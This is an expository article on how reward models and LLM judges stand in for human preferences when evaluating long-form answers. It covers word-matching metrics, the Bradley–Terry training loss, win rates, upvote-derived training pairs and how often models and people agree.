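# Reward models as proxies for human preference in evaluating long-form answers, and their reliability on small datasets

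## Long-form answers, human preferences and reward models

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a question. Developers train it on human judgements of which of two answers is better, so that it gives higher scores to the answers people would prefer. Reward models became common in chatbot training, and researchers also use their scores in place of human judgements that would cost too much to collect. This substitution is most tempting, and hardest to check, for long-form answers, which are a paragraph or more in length and respond to questions with many acceptable answers and no answer key. Whether the score is a fair substitute depends on how closely it follows human judgement and on how much data it is based on, and the data are often scarce.

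### Long-form questions and answers

A program can mark an answer to "What is the capital of France?" by looking for one word, but it cannot do that for "How do jellyfish function without brains or nervous systems?", a question from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) introduced the first large dataset for long-form question answering, built from that forum. It contains 272,000 questions. Each question and at least one of its answers had at least two more upvotes than downvotes. The highest-voted answer is the reference for judging a system's answer. Answers average 130 words. For 63% of the questions, at least one other answer passed the same threshold, so voters had endorsed more than one way of answering.

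Consider two invented answers to the jellyfish question. Answer A, loosely modelled on a real reply from the forum, has about 110 words:

Jellyfish have no backbone, and their bodies are more than 95 per cent water. The rest is mostly jelly inside a thin skin, which is how they got their name. They have no brain, but they do have a simple nervous system and some behaviours they are born with. A fish or a person needs a brain to find food, avoid enemies and look after its young. Jellyfish can manage without one because they mostly drift, and most have such short lives that they never have to learn or remember much.

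Answer B has about 85:

Jellyfish have no brain, but they have nerves. A loose net of nerve cells runs through the body, with a ring around the rim of the bell. Some cells detect light, touch or chemicals in the water. When they fire, the signal spreads through the net and makes the muscles contract, so the bell pulses and the animal swims or turns. Most of what a jellyfish does is a direct response of this kind, so it doesn't need a central organ to make decisions.

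Of two answers to the question of how an animal without a brain senses things and moves, A is longer but B is more complete. B explains how the animal does both. A mentions the nervous system in half a sentence and is mostly about other things. Some readers will still prefer A because it is chattier and easier for a child to follow, but completeness does seem to matter to people. Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026), in *LFQA-HP-1M*, fitted a simple statistical model to human choices between long answers, and of the nine qualities they measured, coherence and completeness had the largest positive weights.

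Studies define long-form answers differently, so two results about them may concern rather different texts. Jahan and colleagues define a long-form question as one that expresses a single need for information and requires several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description. They exclude requests for personal advice, opinions and creative writing, as well as questions that a single fact or a yes or no would settle. Five annotators who applied the definition to borderline cases reached only moderate agreement, even after a round of rewording. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) instead drops every answer shorter than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words). This limit would exclude the average ELI5 answer but include a long solution to a mathematics problem with one correct result.

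### Why matching words against a reference failed

Fan and colleagues measured quality automatically with ROUGE, a metric from summarization research that measures how many words and phrases a system's text shares with a reference text. Its variant ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Fan and colleagues knew that a question could have many valid answers, but still found the metric useful for ranking related systems.

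In the jellyfish pair, if Answer A is the reference, Answer B gets a low mark for being a different answer, since the two share little beyond a few stock words. A text that merely repeats "jellyfish", "brains" and "nervous systems" gets matches without explaining anything.

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) copied each ELI5 question five times in a row and submitted the result as the answer. On the validation questions, this scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L, ahead of two published systems that retrieved documents and wrote answers (18.5 and 16.1). An unrelated answer drawn at random from the training set scored 16.2. On the hidden test questions, the copied question scored between the two systems.

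ROUGE-L was no better at comparing high-scoring answers. Krishna and colleagues built a system that led the public ELI5 leaderboard, with a ROUGE-L of 24.4 on the validation questions. When they scored the longest human answer to each question against the other human answers, the result was lower, at 21.2. Yet volunteers who saw the two side by side chose the human answer 68% of the time and the system's 14%, with ties making up the rest. The score comparison is slightly unfair to the human answers, because Reddit users can read earlier replies before writing their own and may deliberately add something different, which lowers the overlap. But a second answer is often useful because it adds something different, so a measure of quality shouldn't penalize it for that.

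At least 81% of ELI5's validation questions had a paraphrase in the training set, so a system could do well by remembering answers. Later automatic measures compare the meanings of two texts instead of their wording, but Jahan and colleagues point out that they still depend on a fixed human-written reference. Krishna and colleagues concluded that people were needed to evaluate answers.

### Why people compare answers, and why it is slow

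The obvious way to have people evaluate answers is to ask for a grade, say from 1 to 5. However, two raters with the same opinion of an answer may give it a 3 and a 4, and a rater's own standard may drift during the day. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020), a work on evaluating chatbot conversations, argues that grading requires a rater to apply the same standard to every item, while choosing the better of two requires only a comparison between them.

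There is some evidence that people agree more when they compare items than when they grade them. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had art experts both grade and compare the same 150 Chinese paintings. The experts' rankings agreed more closely when derived from comparisons than from grades (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 means identical rankings), and the advantage held when the researchers equalized the number of judgements. Findings about paintings may not carry over to text, but *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) cites machine-translation research from 2007 in which annotators took longer and agreed less when they graded outputs than when they ranked them.

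A comparison records which of two answers a person prefers, but not whether the preferred answer is good. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with human preferences, notes that a comparison can be useful for training even when both answers are wrong.

Comparing is also quick only when the items are short. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long, and each judgement took three to five seconds. Long answers take more time. Krachna and colleagues' volunteers reported spending about two minutes on each pair, and complained that they often did not know enough about the topic to tell whether an answer was correct. Annotators working for CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025),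 in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, took about seven minutes on average to choose between two answers based on a source document. One reason, according to the paper, is that one answer is rarely better in every respect, so the annotator has to weigh one merit against another.

The most careful procedure took longest. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, trained a language model to answer ELI5 questions by searching the web and citing what it found. Their full procedure for one comparison ran like this:

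1. Read the question, and flag it if it makes no sense.
2. Read the first answer and its references, and rate how trustworthy the references are.
3. Mark each claim in the answer for how well the evidence supports it and whether it is relevant.
4. Do the same for the second answer.
5. Rate the two against each other on unsupported claims, useful information and coherence.
6. Give a final verdict on which is more useful overall.

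Most of these steps were optional in nine out of ten comparisons, but a comparison still took about ten minutes on average. The project collected about 21,500 comparisons, which amounts to close to 3,600 hours of work. Comparisons cost more in subjects that need expert judges. The number of pairs also grows quickly with the number of systems, from one pair of answers per question with two systems to 45 with ten.

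### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model lets researchers collect human comparisons once and reuse them to score new answers. Nakano and colleagues started from a language model, removed the final layer that it uses to choose the next word, and trained it to output a single number instead, which makes it a scalar reward model. They trained it on about 16,000 of their comparisons so that the preferred answer in a pair tended to get the higher score. The training formula converts the difference between two scores into a probability that people will prefer one answer. Once trained, the model can score any answer to any question, including answers from systems built after the annotators did their work.

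Nakano and colleagues' annotators recorded which claims lacked support and which were irrelevant, but the reward model was trained only on their final verdicts, with "better" and "much better" treated as the same. The model has to infer what the preferred answers had in common. If they were mostly complete, it may learn to favor completeness, but if they were also mostly long, length will fit the data about as well.

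An LLM judge does a similar job without that training. It is a general language model, like those behind chatbots, prompted to rate an answer or choose between two. One well-known prompt, which Lambert reprints, contains instructions to give an impartial verdict with a short explanation and to disregard the order and length of the answers. The appeal of this method is that nobody has to collect comparisons first. The judge's standards for a good answer come from its general training and the wording of the prompt.

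Language models, like people, appear to be better at comparing texts than at scoring them. In a test on ten documents, *QuRating* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's ranking by writing style was closer to the human ranking when the model compared pairs than when it scored each document out of ten. However, pairwise judgments can be inconsistent. Jahan and colleagues found that some LLM judges preferred one answer to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first. A scalar reward model cannot produce such a cycle because it gives each answer a single score, and scores can always be ordered.

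Usage of the term "reward model" varies. Some developers train a language model on comparisons and have it write its verdict in words, often after written reasoning. Lambert groups these generative reward models with LLM judges. For small datasets, the important distinction is whether a model was trained on human comparisons to judge answers, because the number of comparisons limits how good a model can be only if it was trained on them.

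### What people use the scores for

Reward models first served reinforcement learning, where a model keeps adjusting itself to earn higher scores. Three other uses need no such training loop.

The simplest way to use a reward model in evaluation is to compare two systems. An evaluator puts the same questions to both, and the reward model scores the answers in place of a panel of human voters. The evaluator then reports either the average scores or the win rate, the share of questions on which one system's answer scores higher than the other's.

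A reward model can also choose among candidate answers. In best-of-n selection, a system samples n answers to a question, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Nakano and colleagues used n = 4, 16 and 64. The method requires extra computation but no change to the language model. *Long-form RewardBench* uses it as a practical test of reward models, on the grounds that success on ordinary reward-model benchmarks has not always carried over to actual use. In Nakano and colleagues' study, the reward model chose the answers and people then compared the systems. If the reward model had done both, the comparison would have been biased toward the best-of-64 system, which had already discarded every answer with a lower score.

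The third use is filtering training data. A developer samples several answers to each of many prompts, keeps the ones with the highest scores, and trains the language model to produce answers like them. This is called rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and according to Lambert successful versions have sampled 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt. (Nakano and colleagues use "rejection sampling" to mean best-of-n selection itself.) Mistakes have a more lasting effect here than in best-of-n selection, where a bad choice spoils only one reply, because the model is trained to imitate the bad answers that were kept.

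### What can be small

"Small dataset" can refer to the comparisons used to train the reward model, the questions used to compare systems, or the pool from which a developer picks training examples. A project may have plenty of one and little of another. For example, Jahan and colleagues assembled 1.3 million comparisons from existing sources, but a developer could still use a reward model trained on all of them to compare two systems on only a few dozen questions.

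Training on few comparisons produces a poor reward model. At CH-Wang and colleagues' pace, even 500 comparisons take about 58 hours of annotators' time, so a team with a specialised subject may be unable to collect more. If the longer answer happened to win most of those 500 comparisons, the reward model may score a longer answer above a better one, and it will tend to repeat the mistake on other questions. Scoring more answers does not average this error away, because it always favours longer answers.

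Results on a small set of questions depend partly on luck. CH-Wang and colleagues' human evaluation used 40 prompts. When two systems are compared on 40 questions, each question is worth 2.5 percentage points of win rate, so a handful that happen to suit one system can decide the result, even if every verdict is right. Using more questions would help, but training the reward model on more comparisons would not.

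The size of the training pool depends on the number of prompts and how many answers the developer samples for each. If the only candidates for the jellyfish question are Answer A and something worse, Answer A goes into the training data, however good the reward model is. Sampling more answers makes it more likely that the pool will contain something like Answer B. It also increases the chance of including an answer that scores highly because of a flaw in the reward model, and a developer who selects by score will then pick that answer.

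## From human comparisons to a score

Annotators choose between two answers, whereas a reward model scores one answer at a time. To turn these choices into scores, developers train the reward model using a statistical model of choice. Because of this training, a score shows little more than how an answer compares with other answers to the same question.

### Building a scalar reward model

Reward models are trained on human comparisons between pairs of answers to the same question, usually written by language models. Nakano and colleagues used answers from models of several sizes, trained in several ways, because they had already collected many comparisons to test those models and did not want to waste them. They kept about 5,500 comparisons out of training to check the result. Fifty-six contractors supplied the project's data, and the five busiest supplied about half of it. Their instructions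 gave most weight to unsupported claims, then to whether the answer dealt with the core question, then to extra helpful information, coherence and irrelevant material. This reward model therefore learned the preferences of a small group following particular instructions.

The developer then replaces the last layer of a language model with an output head. The remaining layers turn the text into a long list of numbers, and the head multiplies each number by a weight and adds the results to get the score. The reward model therefore starts with whatever the language model learned about grammar and subject matter, and only the head is trained from scratch.

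The reward model takes the question and answer together as one text and must be able to read all of it. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, chose Longformer, a small model, because it accepts long inputs. Nakano and colleagues started from GPT-3, with up to 175 billion parameters, and included the passages each answer cited in the input.

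### The Bradley–Terry model and the loss

Untrained, the head produces arbitrary numbers. To train it, the developer needs a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952. It makes the chance of one answer being preferred depend only on the difference between the two scores:

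P(B preferred to A) = σ(s(B) − s(A)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function, σ, turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, two points 88% and three points 95%.

Suppose a reward model scores Answer B to the jellyfish question at 2.1 and Answer A at 0.9. The difference is 1.2, and e^(−1.2) is about 0.30, so the implied chance that a person prefers B is 1/(1 + 0.30), or about 77%.

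Training compares such predictions with what annotators chose. The penalty for each comparison, called the loss, is

−log σ(s(preferred) − s(rejected))

If the annotator chose B, the loss is −log 0.77, or 0.26. If the annotator chose A, it is −log 0.23, or 1.46. Training computes the loss for a batch of comparisons and changes the model's weights slightly to lower it, which raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones. The strength of each comparison's push on the scores equals the probability the model gave to the choice the annotator did not make. That is 0.23 if the annotator chose B and 0.77 if they chose A, so the less expected choice, A, pushes the scores more than three times as hard. Nakano and colleagues treated a tie as half a vote for each answer, which makes the loss lowest when the two scores are equal.

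If 100 people judged the jellyfish pair and 77 chose B, the average loss would be lowest at a score difference of 1.2. So the scores can, in principle, reflect how divided people are as well as which answer most of them prefer. But most pairs get only one judgement, so the model has to infer the split from similar pairs, which is hard when there are few of them.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a single number captures an answer's appeal, but people's preferences may not fit that assumption. If Answer B scores 1.2 points above Answer A, the model gives B a 77% chance of being preferred, or odds of 3.3 to 1. If Answer C scores 1.2 points below A, the odds multiply, and B should beat C by 11 to 1, or 92% of the time. Real readers might prefer B to A for its completeness and A to C for its friendly tone, and still split evenly between B and C. A single number also can't distinguish disagreement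 from indifference. If half of all readers always want the simpler explanation and the other half always want the fuller one, the two answers get equal scores, just as they would if no reader had a preference.

### Why scores have no zero point

Add 100 to both jellyfish scores, so that B has 102.1 and A has 100.9. The difference is still 1.2, the implied chance is still 77%, and the loss is the same whichever answer the annotator chose. This works for any constant and, more importantly, for a different constant on each question. Write s(q, B) for the score of Answer B to question q, and let c(q) be any number that depends on the question but not on the answer. Then

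[s(q, B) + c(q)] − [s(q, A) + c(q)] = s(q, B) − s(q, A)

The loss depends on the scores only through this difference, so no number of comparisons can determine c(q). An answer with a score of zero is therefore not necessarily average, and one with a negative score is not necessarily bad. Similarly, an answer about why the sky is blue that scores 3.0 is not necessarily better than the jellyfish answer, which scores 2.1.

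The same weights score every question, so the constants in a trained model's scores aren't random and may even track something sensible. But training never tested them against a human judgement, because no annotator had to choose between an answer about jellyfish and an answer about the sky. A developer who filters training data with one cut-off for all prompts relies on these untested constants.

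Wu and colleagues trained one of their reward models with this loss to judge how complete an answer is. On their development questions, the system they started from had an average score of 0.065, and the improved system had 0.266. On their test questions, the averages were −0.053 and 0.139. Both systems scored lower on the test questions. Their answers may have been less complete, or those questions may have had lower constants, and we can't tell which from the scores. The gap between the two systems, however, was similar on both sets, at 0.20 and 0.19.

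Rescaling the scores does not solve the problem. *WebGLM* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that searches the web and writes answers with citations, and rescales its reward model's scores after training to fit a standard normal distribution, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. This sets the average across all the training questions, but each question keeps its own offset relative to the others. Rescaling also changes the size of the gaps between scores. If the original scores had a standard deviation of 2, the jellyfish gap of 1.2 becomes 0.6, and the sigmoid gives 65% instead of 77%.

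### Turning scores into a measure of a system

An evaluator comparing two systems has to combine scores from many questions. If both systems answer the same questions, subtracting one score from the other on each question removes that question's constant. If they answer different questions, the difference between their average scores is partly a difference between constants.

Even with shared questions, the result depends on how the evaluator adds things up. Here are invented scores for two systems on four questions:

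| Question | System X | System Y | X minus Y | Implied chance that a person prefers X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0 | 1.0 | +6.0 | 99.8% |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 3 | −1.0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 38% |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.9 | −0.5 | 38% |

X's mean score is 1.1 points higher, which for a single pair of answers would mean a 75% chance of being preferred. But X wins only one question out of four, so it loses by win rate. The chances in the last column average 53%, which is the share of votes X should expect from a human panel if the reward model is right.

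A single question makes the mean difference misleading here. A lead of six points counts twice as much as a lead of three, although it only raises the chance that the answer is preferred from 95% to 99.8%. The win rate ignores the size of each lead, so a gap of 0.01 counts as a full win and three near-ties can look like a decisive one. However, it is easier to explain and less sensitive to a few extreme scores.

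Human comparisons also include ties, which scalar scores almost never produce. When Wu and colleagues asked annotators which of two systems gave the better answer overall, they preferred the first in 30.5% of comparisons and the second in 24.5%, and judged the remaining 45% ties. The first system's win rate is 53% if each tie counts as half a win and 55% if ties are excluded. A reward model would score one answer higher in nearly all of those tied pairs, so its win rate could differ considerably from both figures without any single verdict being clearly wrong.

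Nakano and colleagues used score differences to study questions that would have needed too many human judgements. They trained a second reward model on a separate part of their comparisons and used it only for measurement. Doubling the number of human demonstrations used to train the answering system raised its average score on this model by about 0.13, equivalent to people preferring the new version about 53% of the time. They checked the method against human votes, which it predicted well for best-of-n selection up to 64 answers, but they did not recommend it for systems trained by reinforcement learning against a reward model.

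### Win rates against a reference answer

A third measure is each system's win rate against a shared set of reference answers, one per question. Ten systems then need ten sets of comparisons instead of 45, and a new system can be added later. The question's constant cancels as before. But the win rate also depends heavily on the reference answers. If they are weak, every decent system nearly always wins, and the measure can't separate them.

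Nakano and colleagues built WebGPT in 2021 on GPT-3, which is far behind current models, so WebGPT's results now matter mainly for what they show about the measure. The best version used best-of-64 selection. Human judges preferred its answers to those of the project's demonstrators, who had researched and written theirs using the same text-based web browser, 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. Both figures count a tie as half a preference.

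Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 56% win rate is a lead of 0.24 points and a 69% win rate is a lead of 0.80. The difference suggests that the demonstrators would beat the Reddit answers about 64% of the time, but this estimate is unreliable because the two evaluations used different judges and instructions. For the Reddit comparison, Nakano and colleagues hired new contractors, gave them only brief guidance and removed the citations from WebGPT's answers.

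The WebGPT paper treats its comparison with the demonstrators as more meaningful than its comparison with Reddit answers. In the Reddit comparison, judges had no references, which made facts difficult to check, and only brief instructions, so the standard they applied is unclear. WebGPT also wrote in a different style from Reddit users, so judges could often tell which answer was which. Many Reddit questions receive only a few low-effort replies, so an answer can beat the highest-voted one without being good. For example, the highest-voted answer to a question about why certain words are considered bad just recommended a podcast episode on swearing.

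Liu and colleagues later took 200 questions from WebGPT's demonstration website and asked evaluators to rank five answers to each, one from a person and one from each of four systems, with citation marks removed. WebGPT's largest version beat the human answer 45% of the time. Its win rate against human-written answers was therefore 45%, 56% or 69%, depending on who wrote those answers and who judged the comparison. A reward model can replace the human judges, but the win rate still depends on which reference answers are used.

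### Upvotes and constructed pairs

Paid comparisons are slow, and forums already hold millions of votes. Liu and colleagues trained the reward model for WebGLM entirely on these. The votes needed a good deal of cleaning:

1. They kept questions with at least eight answers that each had more than three upvotes.
2. They cut every answer that was longer than the median for its question, and dropped answers shorter than half the median, because an early version of the reward model had favored length over quality.
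3. They ranked the remaining answers by votes and paired only those more than five places apart, since neighbours in the ranking differed too little to teach the model anything.

This left 249,000 pairs on 93,000 questions, more than ten times as many as WebGPT's annotators produced. Even with this many pairs and 70% of its layers frozen, the reward model began to overfit after about one and a half passes through the data, meaning it started memorizing its training examples instead of learning something general.

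In human ratings of WebGLM's answers, choosing answers by reward score raised correctness from 2.76 to 2.81 on a scale from 0 to 3, and the share of truthful answers from 97.0% to 99.8%. The gains were small and the starting scores were already high, while the share of answers that stuck to the sources fell slightly. Another drawback is that the cleaning cut the end off some answers before they reached the reward model, although readers had voted on the whole answers.

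A more basic difference between votes and comparisons is that people can upvote an answer without reading the others. Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, note that an answer's position on the page affects its votes and that popular answers attract more votes. When they trained a model only on votes from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, it gave low scores to ChatGPT answers that people rated highly. Its training data contained only human writing and no plainly off-topic answers.

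Their remedy was to construct pairs in which one answer ought to be better for a known reason. They used five rules in addition to votes:

- An answer to the question beats an answer to a related question. For the jellyfish question, this could be a good explanation of how starfish move.
- An answer that a language model writes with relevant web passages in front of it beats one that it writes from memory.
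- A sound answer beats a copy whose facts a language model has changed in believable ways. The copy of Answer B might place a small brain at the centre of the bell.
- An answer based on relevant passages beats one based on irrelevant passages.
- A merger of the two highest-voted answers beats an answer with fewer votes than either.

Rosset and colleagues showed people samples of each kind of pair and discarded any kind for which people chose the supposed winner less than 70% of the time. Even under the first rule, the reward model scores both texts as answers to the same question, so the constant still cancels.

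They also replaced the Bradley–Terry loss with a margin loss, which penalizes the model only until the preferred answer leads by a set amount. For comparisons based on votes, this amount was the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' vote totals. An answer with ten times as many votes had to lead by one point, and one with twice as many by 0.3. The scores still rank answers to a question, but a one-point lead no longer means a 73% chance of being preferred, because this loss doesn't model probabilities.

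The method let a model with only 220 million parameters judge human and machine writing on one scale. On WebGPT's comparisons, which it had not trained on, it agreed with the annotators 58.1% of the time, against 51.1% with votes alone. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched the annotators 56.7% of the time, so most of the model's improvement over chance could have been achieved by comparing length alone.

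Adding rules also had side effects. After training on the first two rules, the small model preferred the answer written with web passages to the one written from memory in 76% of test pairs. This fell to 53% after training on all five, possibly because each kind of pair then made up a smaller share of a fixed amount of training. The model preferred merged answers to the highest-voted original in 60% of pairs before it trained on merged answers, and in 97% once it did. Such a large increase makes it likely that the model had partly learned to recognize merged text, whether or not the text was more thorough.

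### Scoring one aspect at a time

Wu and colleagues asked annotators to mark the errors in each answer instead of making one overall choice between answers. They then trained three reward models. One predicts whether each clause is irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent. Another predicts whether each sentence contains a false or unverifiable claim. The third scores how complete the whole answer is. Marking the errors in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing all six pairs of four answers.

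Only the completeness model uses the Bradley–Terry loss. The other two output +1 for "no error" and −1 for "error". Because annotators marked errors directly, these scores have no arbitrary constant and mean the same thing on every question. The completeness model predicted people's choices better than a model trained on overall preferences did (70.9% against 57.2%), which fits the idea that narrow questions are easier to judge than broad ones.

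Separate scores make conflicts between qualities visible. When Wu and colleagues trained a system on a weighted sum of the three scores, raising the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4 made its answers about a third shorter and less complete. When they removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer, with large parts copied from the source passages, and the completeness score rose sharply. A single overall score also contains some trade-off between qualities, but nobody can see or adjust it. The drawback of separate scores is that somebody has to choose the weights, and two evaluators who choose different weights may rank the same systems differently.

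Wu and colleagues did not use their reward models to score ChatGPT's answers, because they had trained them on the output of a much smaller model and doubted that the reward models would generalize to ChatGPT's. The same doubt applies to any reward model that scores answers from systems unlike those that produced its training pairs.

### Checklists, ratings and written verdicts

Some designs don't use comparisons. *From General Reward to Targeted Reward* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the overall judgement with a reading test called ProxyReward. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial language model, first writes a question that needs a long answer, then about 15 true-or-false checks on what a good answer should cover. Another language model writes the answer. GPT-4o-mini then uses that answer to judge each check true or false, and the score is the share it gets right. For jellyfish, one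 check might be whether they have cells that detect light. Only Answer B contains this information.

The score is easy to interpret, since 12 correct checks out of 15 give 0.8 on any question. But scores aren't quite comparable between questions, because some checklists are harder than others. Guo and colleagues found that answers on scientific subjects regularly scored higher than answers on literature or history. The test also relies on GPT-4o-mini using only the text it is given. The correct reply to most checks is "true", so a model that draws on its own knowledge, or tends to agree, could give a high score to an answer that contains very little information. There is little evidence that people share ProxyReward's judgements. On ten pairs of answers, it matched the majority of three experts eight times, while an LLM judge matched the majority five times. A checklist of facts also doesn't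 measure whether an answer is clear or pleasant to read.

Li, Chang and colleagues (2025) went back to grades in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*. They trained PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters, on 19,000 answers rated from 1 to 5, with the ratings converted to a scale from 0 to 1. A score of 0.75 always corresponds to a rating of 4, so its meaning is as stable as the raters' standards. PrefBERT takes a reference answer and a candidate answer as input, but not the question. Like word-matching metrics, it may therefore give a lower score to a good answer that takes a different approach from the reference, even though it compares meaning rather than wording.

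Li and colleagues used PrefBERT's scores to train small language models, with a method that samples several answers to a prompt and subtracts their average score from each. This subtraction cancels any constant added to all of a prompt's scores, so the training did not need PrefBERT's fixed scale. Four members of the team then rated answers from seven systems without knowing which system wrote each one. The system trained with PrefBERT averaged 3.36 out of 5, compared with 3.21 for the same model before training. A system trained with a larger, comparison-based reward model averaged 2.55, and its answers had grown to an average of 710 words. The exact figures need some caution, because the published overall average of 3.36 is lower than the same system's average on each of the three datasets it combines, which is arithmetically impossible.

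Their work also uses the term "win rate" in a way that can mislead. They fitted the Bradley–Terry model with one strength for each system, instead of one score for each answer, and reported the strengths as percentages that add up to 100. In a separate evaluation with GPT-4 as judge, the PrefBERT-trained system had a "win rate" of 11.6% and an untrained model more than twice its size had 6.4%. These are shares of a total split among 15 systems, not the percentage of comparisons each system won. Together they imply that the first system would beat the second about 64% of the time.

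Developers can train generative reward models on ordinary comparisons too, by rewarding written analyses that end in the choice people made. Reasoning before the verdict is appealing for long answers because the model can go through the claims one by one, while a scalar reward model has to produce its number straight after reading. LLM judges often reason first as well. Li and colleagues had GPT-4 write out its reasoning before each grade, citing earlier research in which this order brought grades closest to human ones.

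A person can check at least part of the written analysis, but the verdict carries less information than a scalar score. If it only names the better answer, it can only be used to calculate a win rate. If it is a grade, many answers get the same one. Rosset and colleagues asked GPT-4 to critique answers and then score them out of 100, and even on that scale it gave equal scores to 26% of the pairs in one match-up between two systems.

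## How often reward models agree with people about long answers

The standard test of a reward model is its pairwise accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the answer a person preferred. Random guessing gets 50%. A good result is less obvious, because people often disagree about long answers and no model can match both preferences.

### How often people agree with each other

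For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired 13 experts in seven fields, including biology, economics and law, to compare pairs of answers to Reddit questions. Some pairs contained two Reddit users' answers, and others contained one user's answer and one from GPT-3. The experts made 260 comparisons across 140 pairs. Each comparison took 15 to 30 minutes, including a written explanation. Two experts who judged the same pair chose the same answer about 80% of the time, compared with 73% for WebGPT's contractors.

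The experts disagreed mainly because they weighted qualities differently. For example, one question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. One answer named both a hormone and exposure to the sun, while the other gave a single theory. The expert preferred the first because it was more complete, but noted that neither mentioned genetics. Someone who cared more about depth than coverage could reasonably have chosen the second.

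To see what drove these choices, Xu and colleagues read 50 explanations from their experts and 50 from WebGPT's contractors. Factual accuracy came up in 36 of the experts' explanations and 20 of the contractors'. Completeness was the deciding factor 12 times for experts and 6 times for contractors, who relied more on conciseness and specific detail. The most common deciding factor for both groups was how easy the answer was to follow. The two groups judged different questions, and the experts wrote about three times as much, so they had more room to mention accuracy. Still, a reward model trained on the contractors' choices may learn to give accuracy and completeness less weight than an expert would.

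*LegalRewardBench* (2026) is a newer set of 1,331 pairs of long answers to legal questions. People judged 5% of the pairs without seeing each other's verdicts, and they also agreed about 80% of the time.

It is tempting to treat 80% as the highest accuracy a reward model could reach, but a perfect one might do better. Suppose that on every pair, a share p of experts prefers the same answer. Two experts agree if both choose that answer or both choose the other one, which has a probability of

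p² + (1 − p)²

If each expert independently picks the majority's choice about 89% of the time on every pair, two experts agree about 80% of the time. A reward model that always picked the majority's choice would then match a single expert about 89% of the time. If experts are instead unanimous on 60% of pairs and evenly split on the other 40%, two experts still agree 80% of the time (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5), but no model can match a single expert more often than that. When human agreement is 80%, the highest rate at which a model can match a single expert is therefore between 80% and 89%, depending on how the disagreement is spread across pairs.

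### Reward models against a rule about length

Xu and colleagues used WebGPT's comparisons to train a small scalar reward model (176 million parameters) and a version of GPT-3 (roughly 6 billion) that read both answers and picked the better one. On 129 of the expert pairs, the scalar model was right 67% of the time and the GPT-3 version 69%. Always choosing the longer answer was right 68% of the time. The highest and lowest results differ by only about three pairs, so training on thousands of human comparisons gave no measurable improvement over choosing the longer answer.

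Those models are very old, but much stronger ones have done little better on the expert comparisons. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2026) tested several LLM judges on those comparisons. GPT-5 agreed with the experts 69% of the time, GPT-4o 70%, and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the best of the judges, 74%.

The success of the length rule doesn't prove that the experts were biased, since a longer answer has more room to be complete. Still, people tend to choose longer answers. In *RSI Arena* (2026), where people voted between answers from models that AI agents had trained, the longer answer won 72% of 999 decisive votes. It won 57% when the lengths were within a factor of 1.2, and 81% when one answer was more than 6.7 times as long as the other. This is partly because some of the weaker models often gave very short answers. But the length rule fails on the largest set of expert comparisons.

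### Comparisons against a reference answer

That set is *LFQA-E*, which has 7,323 comparisons on 1,618 questions. The 6,130 English comparisons use recent questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", and the 1,193 Chinese ones use examination questions. Annotators with relevant training picked out the key points in an expert-approved reference answer. They checked which of the two candidate answers contained more of these points, and either chose one or declared a tie.

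This procedure makes the task clearer but narrower, because an answer gets no credit for a good point that the reference leaves out, as with word matching. The comparisons are also deliberately close. The human answers in each pair had similar votes or marks, and the machine answers came from two models of similar ability, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5-turbo.

Three people with doctorates did the same task to provide a human baseline. They matched the annotators' labels 83% of the time in English and 77% in Chinese. The reward models matched them between 54% and 66% of the time in English. Two scalar models from the Skywork series scored lowest, at 54% and 56%, about the same as the word-matching metric ROUGE at 55.5%. Two generative reward models called RM-R1, which write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, scored 65% and 66%. GPT-5 scored 65% with no special training as a judge.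 The best automated result in English was 71%, from ChatEval, a method that combines several GPT-4o judgements, but it scored only 50% in Chinese.

Ties put scalar reward models at a disadvantage, because their scores are almost never equal, even after Fan and colleagues rounded them to three decimal places. If a share t of the comparisons are ties, and a scalar model gets them all wrong, then

overall accuracy = (1 − t) × accuracy on the other comparisons

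An appendix gives the fairer comparison, without the ties:

| Model | Type | English, with ties | English, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama | Scalar reward model | 54.4% | 56.7% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma | Scalar reward model | 56.0% | 58.2% |
| RM-R1 (Qwen2.5) | Generative reward model | 64.9% | 67.5% |
| RM-R1 (DeepSeek) | Generative reward model | 65.7% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4o | LLM judge | 61.7% | 66.3% |

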